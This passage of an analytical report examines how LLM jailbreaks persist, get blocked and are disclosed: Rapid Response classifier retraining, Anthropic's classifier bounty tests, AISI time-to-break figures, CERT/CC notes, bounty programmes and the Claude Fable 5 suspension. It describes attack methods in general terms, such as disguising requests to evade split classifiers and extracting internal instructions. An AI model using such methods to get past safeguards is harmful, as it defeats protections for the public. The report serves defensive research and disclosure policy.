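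Gemini also lost some protection. In December 2023, it refused to claim that vaccines cause autism or that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, even with a jailbreak. Two years later, Gemini 3.0 Pro gave false answers on all six subjects, including these two, every time the researchers used one of the two jailbreaks. The newer model was better at refusing direct requests, so a test without jailbreaks would have shown only improvement.

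Both techniques were already common in September 2023. Twenty-six months later, they still succeeded in 191 of 240 attempts (about 80%) on Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok, but in no attempts on Claude or ChatGPT. Developers can evidently block these techniques, but four large companies had not done so. Their reasons are unknown, but they may have been reluctant to refuse harmless requests for fiction or medical information, or may have considered health disinformation a low priority.

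The tests provide little evidence about whether reporting a problem leads to a fix. The developers of the three chatbots that had answered in September never confirmed receiving the report. ChatGPT became harder to misuse by December, but OpenAI may have made that change for other reasons. The samples were also small, with five attempts per subject in December 2023. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok have all moved to newer models since the last test.

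Fire and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found a similar case of neglect. In spring 2025 they tested leading models with a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and many were still vulnerable. They then extended it into a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tested. When they contacted the companies, some did not reply, and others said their reward programmes for security flaws did not cover jailbreaks.

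The paper doesn't name the models that failed, or give success rates or evidence that a company had tried to block the original post. It is therefore weak evidence that fixes fail. But like the forum prompt that stayed online for 240 days, it shows that publicizing a jailbreak doesn't guarantee a fix.

### Blocking variants from a single example

Developers might do better by blocking a whole family of jailbreaks as soon as they see one member of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six published techniques and three models, including GPT-4o. They gave the defence one successful example of each technique. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, applied to other harmful requests, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that checked incoming prompts.

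The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attempts with the same techniques by 99.6%. The researchers had also prepared variants that the classifier had never seen, some of which combined two known techniques. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%. When the classifier trained without the imitations, an average of 12% of all these attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

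A simpler defence, a filter that matched text patterns written by a language model, also did well against the original techniques but was much worse against the variants. This supports the view that such a filter is useful for the first hours and a retrained classifier for longer.

A 15-fold reduction in success rate makes a determined person work harder but doesn't stop them. If a variant used to succeed 60% of the time, a user would have needed fewer than two attempts on average. At 4%, a fifteenth of that rate, the same user needs 25. Someone who pastes the original prompt, which succeeds 0.25% of the time, needs 400, and many casual copiers would presumably give up long before then. Each failure also gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

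Real attackers could do better than these figures suggest. Peng and colleagues wrote their variants in advance, whereas attackers would try new wordings against the retrained classifier and share the ones that worked. They also assumed that the developer had already noticed the first successful attack. If a closed group keeps its technique quiet, the developer may take much longer to notice it than to retrain the classifier.

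The retrained classifier blocked few additional harmless requests. But the researchers drew the harmless training examples from the same collection they used for the test, so the classifier might block harmless requests more often when they differ from those in the collection.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit as the safety case, which is that fast fixes work better against misuse that takes many exchanges than against harm from a single answer. In group harassment, stopping a technique after a day could prevent most of the messages the group would have sent over a month, but it wouldn't help the people who received messages on the first day.

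### Anthropic's classifier tests

By January 2026 Anthropic had paid people to try to break four successive classifier systems, all of which protected against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first system used one classifier for incoming prompts and another for outgoing answers. Attackers beat it by disguising a request or an answer so that neither classifier could detect the harm by checking only its half of the conversation. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt.

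That classifier took a lot of compute to run, so for the third system Anthropic put a lighter one in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. The fourth system replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier.

Testers tried to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A technique counted as serious if it got at least six of the questions answered in at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

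| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts per serious jailbreak | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of work against the fourth system, testers found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. The fourth system also needed 3.5% as much computing power as the first. This matters for fixes because a developer is more likely to check every conversation if the check takes little computing power.

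Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the fourth system, meaning one that answers all eight questions. But elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field. The serious jailbreak met that definition, and since it answered six of the eight questions, it would also meet a three-quarters standard like FAR.AI's. The result is impressive under either definition, but "one in 198,000 attempts" summarizes it better than "none".

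The trend across the four systems is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the fourth system had been no better than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the fourth system and the two before it could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments during the series, and the systems protected different Claude models.

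Attempts by paid volunteers may not be the hardest test of a system. Volunteers made 569,000 attempts on the third system without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer every question. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The attacks that beat the first system also made the model's answers worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%. The difference between the two reduced scores suggests that an attacker who kept looking might find a version that did less damage. Better classifiers may still help, even if they don't stop every attacker, by forcing attackers to disguise their requests in ways that make the answers worse.

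### How long experts need

AISI records how long its experts take to break each model. This gives a measure of progress across companies, though Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric." The table combines his figures with later ones for named models.

| Reported | Model | Time to find a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An unnamed model | About 10 minutes, with a public attack |
| December 2025 | An unnamed model released six months later | More than 7 hours |
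| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Hours for a single exchange, days for long tasks |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Within hours for some jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. CNAS takes the Fable 5 result from Anthropic's documentation. For GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch. These jailbreaks also worked on long tasks and did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

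Expert time rose about 40-fold between the two unnamed models, then showed no clear increase in the first half of 2026. The safeguards probably improved in those months. OpenAI, for example, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But attackers improved too, notably with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that AISI announced in February 2026. Expert time depends on both attacks and safeguards, so it can stay the same while both improve.

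The figures are hard to compare for other reasons too. A jailbreak for a single answer is easier to find than one that survives a long task, and the two later OpenAI results concern hacking, where harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. The difficulty also varies by company. Davies reported that, among models current in late 2025, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

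### Whether temporary fixes are enough

On a pessimistic reading of this record, every fix is temporary. AISI had broken every system it tested by December 2025, and Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. On a more hopeful reading, imperfect safeguards are enough if they make jailbreaks so difficult to find that few people succeed. CNAS accepts both points, describing all models as vulnerable in principle but arguing that good defences can make attacks as difficult as possible in practice.

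Developers can keep particular techniques blocked for a long time, although the pessimistic reading is right about models. Claude refused every health disinformation request on all three test dates, over 26 months and several changes of model. ChatGPT went from answering every direct request to refusing every request, with or without a jailbreak. Old techniques still worked on other chatbots mostly because nobody had fixed them or because a company had lost a protection it once had. A company that wants to stop casual copying can address these failures of effort and maintenance.

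The hopeful reading has good support for a few companies and a few subjects. Anthropic's testers needed more attempts to break its later classifiers, and FAR.AI's search cost far more on the strongest models than on the weakest. But the cost has to be high compared with how long a jailbreak lasts. Suppose one expert publishes a jailbreak, waits until the developer fixes it, and then immediately starts looking for the next. The share of the time that the public has a working jailbreak is

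share = L / (L + S)

where L is how long each jailbreak lasts and S is how long the search takes. If the search takes six hours, as it did for GPT-5.5, and each fix takes three days, the public has a working jailbreak 92% of the time. If the search takes 30 hours, as it did for Anthropic's fourth system, the share falls to 71%. A developer that also fixed each jailbreak within a day would reduce it to 44%.

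The calculation overstates the shares by assuming that the expert works without sleep, and understates them by assuming that there is only one expert, with no jailbreaks in reserve. If several people were searching, or one person kept spare variants, the public would almost always have a working jailbreak. At the current level of effort needed to find jailbreaks, strong safeguards protect the public mainly because few of the people who can break them publish what they find. AISI's team reports its jailbreaks to the developers, and many skilled hobbyists apparently lose interest or never try the hardest targets.

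Nobody has measured the time between a fix and the next public jailbreak that works equally well. If that time is getting longer, fixes are becoming more effective even though each one eventually fails. The forum studies recorded when prompts appeared, and AISI records how long its own experts take to find jailbreaks, but neither dataset covers both the fix and the public replacement.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had some of the best test results of any developer, so the pause suggests that even strong filters may not be good enough for the next generation of models. The pause also fits the hopeful reading, since waiting for better filters only makes sense if they are possible.

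The pause keeps the public from jailbreaking Anthropic's new models, but it doesn't affect models already available or other companies' models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, they will match today's best public models by the middle of 2027, whether or not Anthropic has improved its filters by then.

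## What disclosure records show

A developer can only fix a jailbreak it knows about, and it often learns of one from the person who found it. That person might instead post the technique, sell it or tell nobody. The software security industry settled on a compromise between these choices decades ago, but AI companies have adopted only parts of it.

### How software companies handle a reported flaw

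Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company and keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the company writes a fix. Gleave says the embargo usually lasts a few months. The finder publishes the flaw when the fix is ready or the embargo runs out. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and customers learn from the publication that they should install the fix.

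If a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can notify them all and set a common date for disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Governments encourage the practice. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July that American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies had jointly told companies how to run a disclosure programme, including how to promise researchers legal protection.

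### Why jailbreaks are harder to disclose

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so the finder has to report the flaw to several competitors, each with its own forms and rules. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The companies will finish their fixes at different times. If the finder publishes when the first company is ready, the other companies' models are still vulnerable, but waiting for the slowest may mean never publishing.

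Jailbreak fixes are also partial. A software patch usually removes the flaw, whereas a retrained classifier blocks a technique and similar ones most of the time. Publishing the technique after such a fix gives readers a starting point for finding a variant that still works. Copies of open-weight models never get the fix, so no fix would mark the end of an embargo meant to protect them.

A jailbreak report is also dangerous in itself, because it usually contains a prompt that anyone can paste. Turning a software flaw into an attack has traditionally required skill. Everyone who handles a jailbreak report could leak it or use it. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it, a report sent to 12 organisations would have about an 11% chance of leaking.

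One of the usual reasons for publishing a flaw is to get users to install the fix. This reason also doesn't apply to hosted models, because the developer fixes them for everyone at once. Publication can still inform other developers, let outsiders check the fix and embarrass a company that has done nothing.

AI is making software flaws harder to disclose in some of the same ways. The Hacker News reported Anthropic's finding that its Mythos-class models can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, and sometimes minutes. This makes an advisory almost as easy to misuse as a jailbreak prompt. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a software maintainer who is tempted to give up embargoes for flaws that researchers find with AI, because other people could easily find them too. Keeping jailbreaks secret has the same weakness if several people are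 likely to discover similar ones.

### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

According to Gleave, by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run private bounty programmes, which pay for reports but require the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic added an open programme for hacking after the Fable 5 episode.

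| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | What the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Nothing about a jailbreak without permission, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's private bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Nothing without permission |
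| Anthropic's open programme | Anyone | Hacking jailbreaks on Fable 5 | The finding, at a time coordinated with Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and gives participants free access to a model for testing. Anthropic alone decides how much to pay for a finding, using a private rubric. The open programme pays nothing, but it lets finders report the same jailbreak to other companies. Gleave considers it unclear whether the private agreements allow this. An agreement meant to keep a technique from criminals may therefore also keep it from other developers whose models have the same weakness.

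Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, where these exist. Google argues that problems with a model's content need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique rather than one bad answer, or to follow up a report. He also disputes Google's reason, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in their experiment.

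*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, and the team thinks this is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

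The specialised programmes also leave out the harms that crowds can most easily cause. Someone who finds a group using a shared technique to harass people can't report it through a bounty for biology or hacking. Evidence of child sexual abuse is also hard to report, because sending an illegal image of a child to a company can itself be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this.

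Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports. Gleave cites legal scholars who warned that a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence. The incentive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence.

### An unanswered report to xAI

Rich Barton-Cooper, Gleave's co-author, manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the email address the company gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

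This is one researcher's account, and xAI's side is not public. The company may have acted on his email without telling him. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak with his technique in autumn 2025, but Grok 4.5 almost always resisted it when he tested again in 2026. He could not tell whether xAI had responded to his report or improved its safeguards for other reasons.

If the company did fix his technique, it left many others working, since FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. When a company doesn't announce a fix, the person who found the jailbreak also can't judge when it is safe to publish.

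### Jailbreaks that affect several companies

CERT/CC treats some jailbreaks much like software flaws. In January 2025 it published a note on a ChatGPT jailbreak that its staff had reproduced several times. In their tests, ChatGPT removed the offending prompt for breaking the rules and then answered it anyway. According to the note, OpenAI has mitigated the problem. The note includes a reply from the company but no date for the fix.

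CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost identical text on different companies' services. The first affected eight services and the second seven. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The companies therefore had between 17 and 50 days to respond, a much shorter embargo than the few months Gleave describes.

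The note's summary says that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but its entries for individual companies don't confirm this. Six of the seven entries give the company's status as unknown and contain no statement. The seventh marks DeepSeek as unaffected by the first technique, although the summary lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The summary also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but Microsoft has no entry. The note describes roughly how both techniques work but doesn't show which services remained vulnerable.

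FLARE-AI is meant to make such reports easier to send and compare. It grew out of earlier work on coordinated reporting, including *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which called for better infrastructure and protections for researchers. Its developers, from several universities and other organisations, released a demonstration version on 1 July 2026 after consulting 49 experts. A finder fills in one form with six required fields, chooses from a list of affected developers, coordinators and databases, and gets a report in a standard format. Finders who want to handle the disclosure themselves can download the report without sending it to anyone.

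FLARE-AI can also pass reports to CERT/CC, whose staff then decide whether to contact other companies that might share the weakness. McIlvenny, an adviser to the project quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, points out that somebody who finds a flaw in one model can rarely check every other product built on similar technology. FLARE-AI makes reporting easier, but at its launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and it can't oblige a company to reply.

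Developers can also share jailbreaks with one another. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gleave asks the members to publish how much they use the agreement, because outsiders can't tell whether one company's report has ever led another to fix the same weakness.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

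Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

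Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, began testing Fable 5 that week. The jailbroken model identified flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Three days before that article, Fortune (2026) had reported that the date of this first contact was unclear. Anthropic can't have had the report for more than about three days before the government acted.

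On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

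On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

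Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison (2026) recorded that a script he had left running lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's fullest public explanation. In his account, reported by Tom's Hardware, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic found the jailbreak, the government warned Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. He accused the company of putting the product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access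 instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding.

Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor flaws that were already public, and it said other models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop almost every new release in the industry, because nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak. It also objected to the procedure. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

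The two sides agree that officials asked for action and that Anthropic did not take the model down voluntarily. They disagree about how much explanation the company received and whether the jailbreak justified a recall.

The Amazon jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the suspension. The Hacker News cites a Semafor report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post also reported a loss of trust over how many organisations Anthropic had allowed to use Mythos.

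Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without a deal. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so users still get an answer. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge whether the fix justifies the extra blocking.

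### What testing settled about Fable 5

Anthropic's own tests supported its main argument. Weaker models could find the same flaws, and Anthropic reported that all eight other models it listed, including its small, cheap model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws.

Anthropic gave a copy of the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who says the company did not pay her. She concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software need every day. They tested the model on code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws, and they needed several manual steps to get their final results. She thought the requests worked because they were defensive, and that a model that refused them would be worse at repairing software.

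The government also had a point. Anthropic's first statement mentioned the discovery of flaws, but the company didn't describe the code for exploiting one of them until the end of June. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block the development of such code. The safeguards had therefore let through a kind of code they were meant to stop, even if it was harmless in this case.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the only public account of their assessment is Anthropic's. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so it had no obvious reason to favor the company.

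None of this is an independent published test of whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new. Moussouris reviewed the report but did not publish an experiment, and FAR.AI's search took place after the fix. The available evidence favours Anthropic's view that the technique added little, but it doesn't settle whether pausing the model for a few days while officials checked would have been a reasonable precaution.

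The episode is also unusual among disclosure records because it has dates. Anthropic had a fix in use at most about three weeks after receiving the report, and for most of that time nobody outside the company could have used the technique on Fable 5. Government pressure certainly got attention, but it also took a model away from all its users. Someone who saw this happen and then finds another minor jailbreak might hesitate to report it to anyone.

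### Two finders who withheld their techniques

Pliny the Liberator usually publishes his work. In June 2026 he publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and posted what he described as the model's internal instructions. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the instructions were genuine. In July, however, he withheld a universal jailbreak. It does not appear to have become public since, and no developer seems to have announced a fix.

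Barton-Cooper's decision to keep his code private is much better documented. He had been building a tool for AI safety research and planned to release the code. In September 2025 he realised that a prompt in it could become a universal jailbreak, and he got it working reliably on one model in two or three hours. He began contacting the affected companies, and in 2026 he published test results for 23 models but withheld the prompt. He offered the full details to affected developers and government safety institutes.

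By his account, some developers have fixed the problem, while others have released new models that are still vulnerable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 34% of his harmful test requests with its reasoning set low and 25% with it set high. The newer Claude models he tested answered none. He has not released the prompt.

Pliny and Barton-Cooper had already reached similar ideas separately. Pliny had posted a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 that used some of the same methods as Barton-Cooper's slightly older one. Keeping Barton-Cooper's prompt secret did not stop someone else from inventing a similar one. His prompt combined methods that researchers had already published, so other skilled people could probably do the same. His secrecy still protects against people who would use a finished prompt but could not write one.

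His results also show that finders can withhold a prompt while still telling the public that the technique exists and which companies have failed to stop it. Even this carries a risk, because attackers can use a list of vulnerable models to decide where to try first.

### Publishing immediately, later or never

The best argument for immediate publication is that it can force a company to act. Microsoft strengthened Designer after 404 Media's report on the Taylor Swift images, but press attention to victims probably mattered more than publication of the technique. Publicity often fails to force a fix, and well-known techniques kept producing health disinformation for years.

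The best-documented harm from disclosure is that abusers copy the techniques, as they did with DAN and the guide that 4chan users followed. That guide seemed to include a method from a 404 Media article, which suggests that journalists and researchers can spread a technique even when they mean to expose it.

Publication might still be worthwhile if a closed group is already using the technique, but it prevents no harm if only its discoverers have it. In the earlier example, a leak reduced total harm only if the technique would otherwise have kept working for about another 120 days, and the same condition applies to deliberate publication.

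A deadline can bring some of the benefit of immediate publication without the harm. The finder tells the company privately and promises to publish on a certain date, which gives the company a reason to fix the jailbreak before then. This only works if companies believe the threat. A finder who would never release a dangerous prompt can still threaten to publish the test results and the dates on which the company received and answered the report.

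Permanent secrecy makes most sense for jailbreaks that help with weapons, where one successful user could do enormous harm and a variant may survive the fix. Even then, keeping the prompt secret doesn't require hiding that a developer took six months to respond. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would let NDAs cover prompts and harmful answers, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let finders inform governments and other affected companies. This seems better than banning discussion even of jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

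There is little record of published disclosures helping other developers learn, though in theory they should. CERT/CC notified seven companies about the two jailbreaks in 2025, but its note does not show which companies changed anything as a result. Learning may be common inside companies or through the Frontier Model Forum, where outsiders can't see it.

A finder who gets no reply could also sell the technique. Gleave notes that Anthropic has argued that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could push people toward the black market. Criminals do advertise jailbreaks, but none of the documented sales involves a finder who first tried to report the technique. Black-market prices are too poorly documented to show whether the $35,000 bounty is enough to compete. FAR.AI's estimate of $14,200 to find a jailbreak for Fable 5 is only a lower bound, so the bounty might not cover an honest finder's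 costs.

An embargo of several months is probably too long for jailbreaks used for harassment or misinformation. A private report with a deadline of days would suit them better. If the company ignores the report, the finder can give evidence of the harm to a journalist or regulator without making the prompt public. A longer wait does less harm when nobody seems to be using the technique.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

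Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearing house that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year, check who the finders are and grade each jailbreak by a common standard. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Participating developers would fund bounties for the finders, who could publish with credit once the embargo ended.

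A clearing house could provide the neutral judge of severity that the Fable 5 dispute lacked, and finders would not have to negotiate with each company separately. But its large collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Funding from developers could also weaken its independence, and companies that ignore reports today might decline to join.

The US government has begun to build a clearing house for software flaws under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Anthropic has promised to take part and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks of its models. The government could also use these arrangements to coordinate work on jailbreaks. However, jailbreaks and software flaws need different fixes, and a channel limited to national security would not cover most harassment.

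Developers can make some changes without waiting for a new institution. Gleave and Barton-Cooper ask them to publish their grading rules, keep reporting channels open all year and let finders appeal to an independent expert. An appeal would be particularly useful when a company rates a finding as minor and the finder disagrees.

The clearing house would also publish how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak, which companies rarely disclose now. CERT/CC's notes give dates for notification and publication but not for fixes, and the record on Storm-2139 also lacks fix dates. Even with the date of the first fix, a record would be incomplete without a later test of whether reworded versions of the jailbreak still worked. Anthropic's open programme lets finders publish what they reported and when, so finders could start building such a record themselves.
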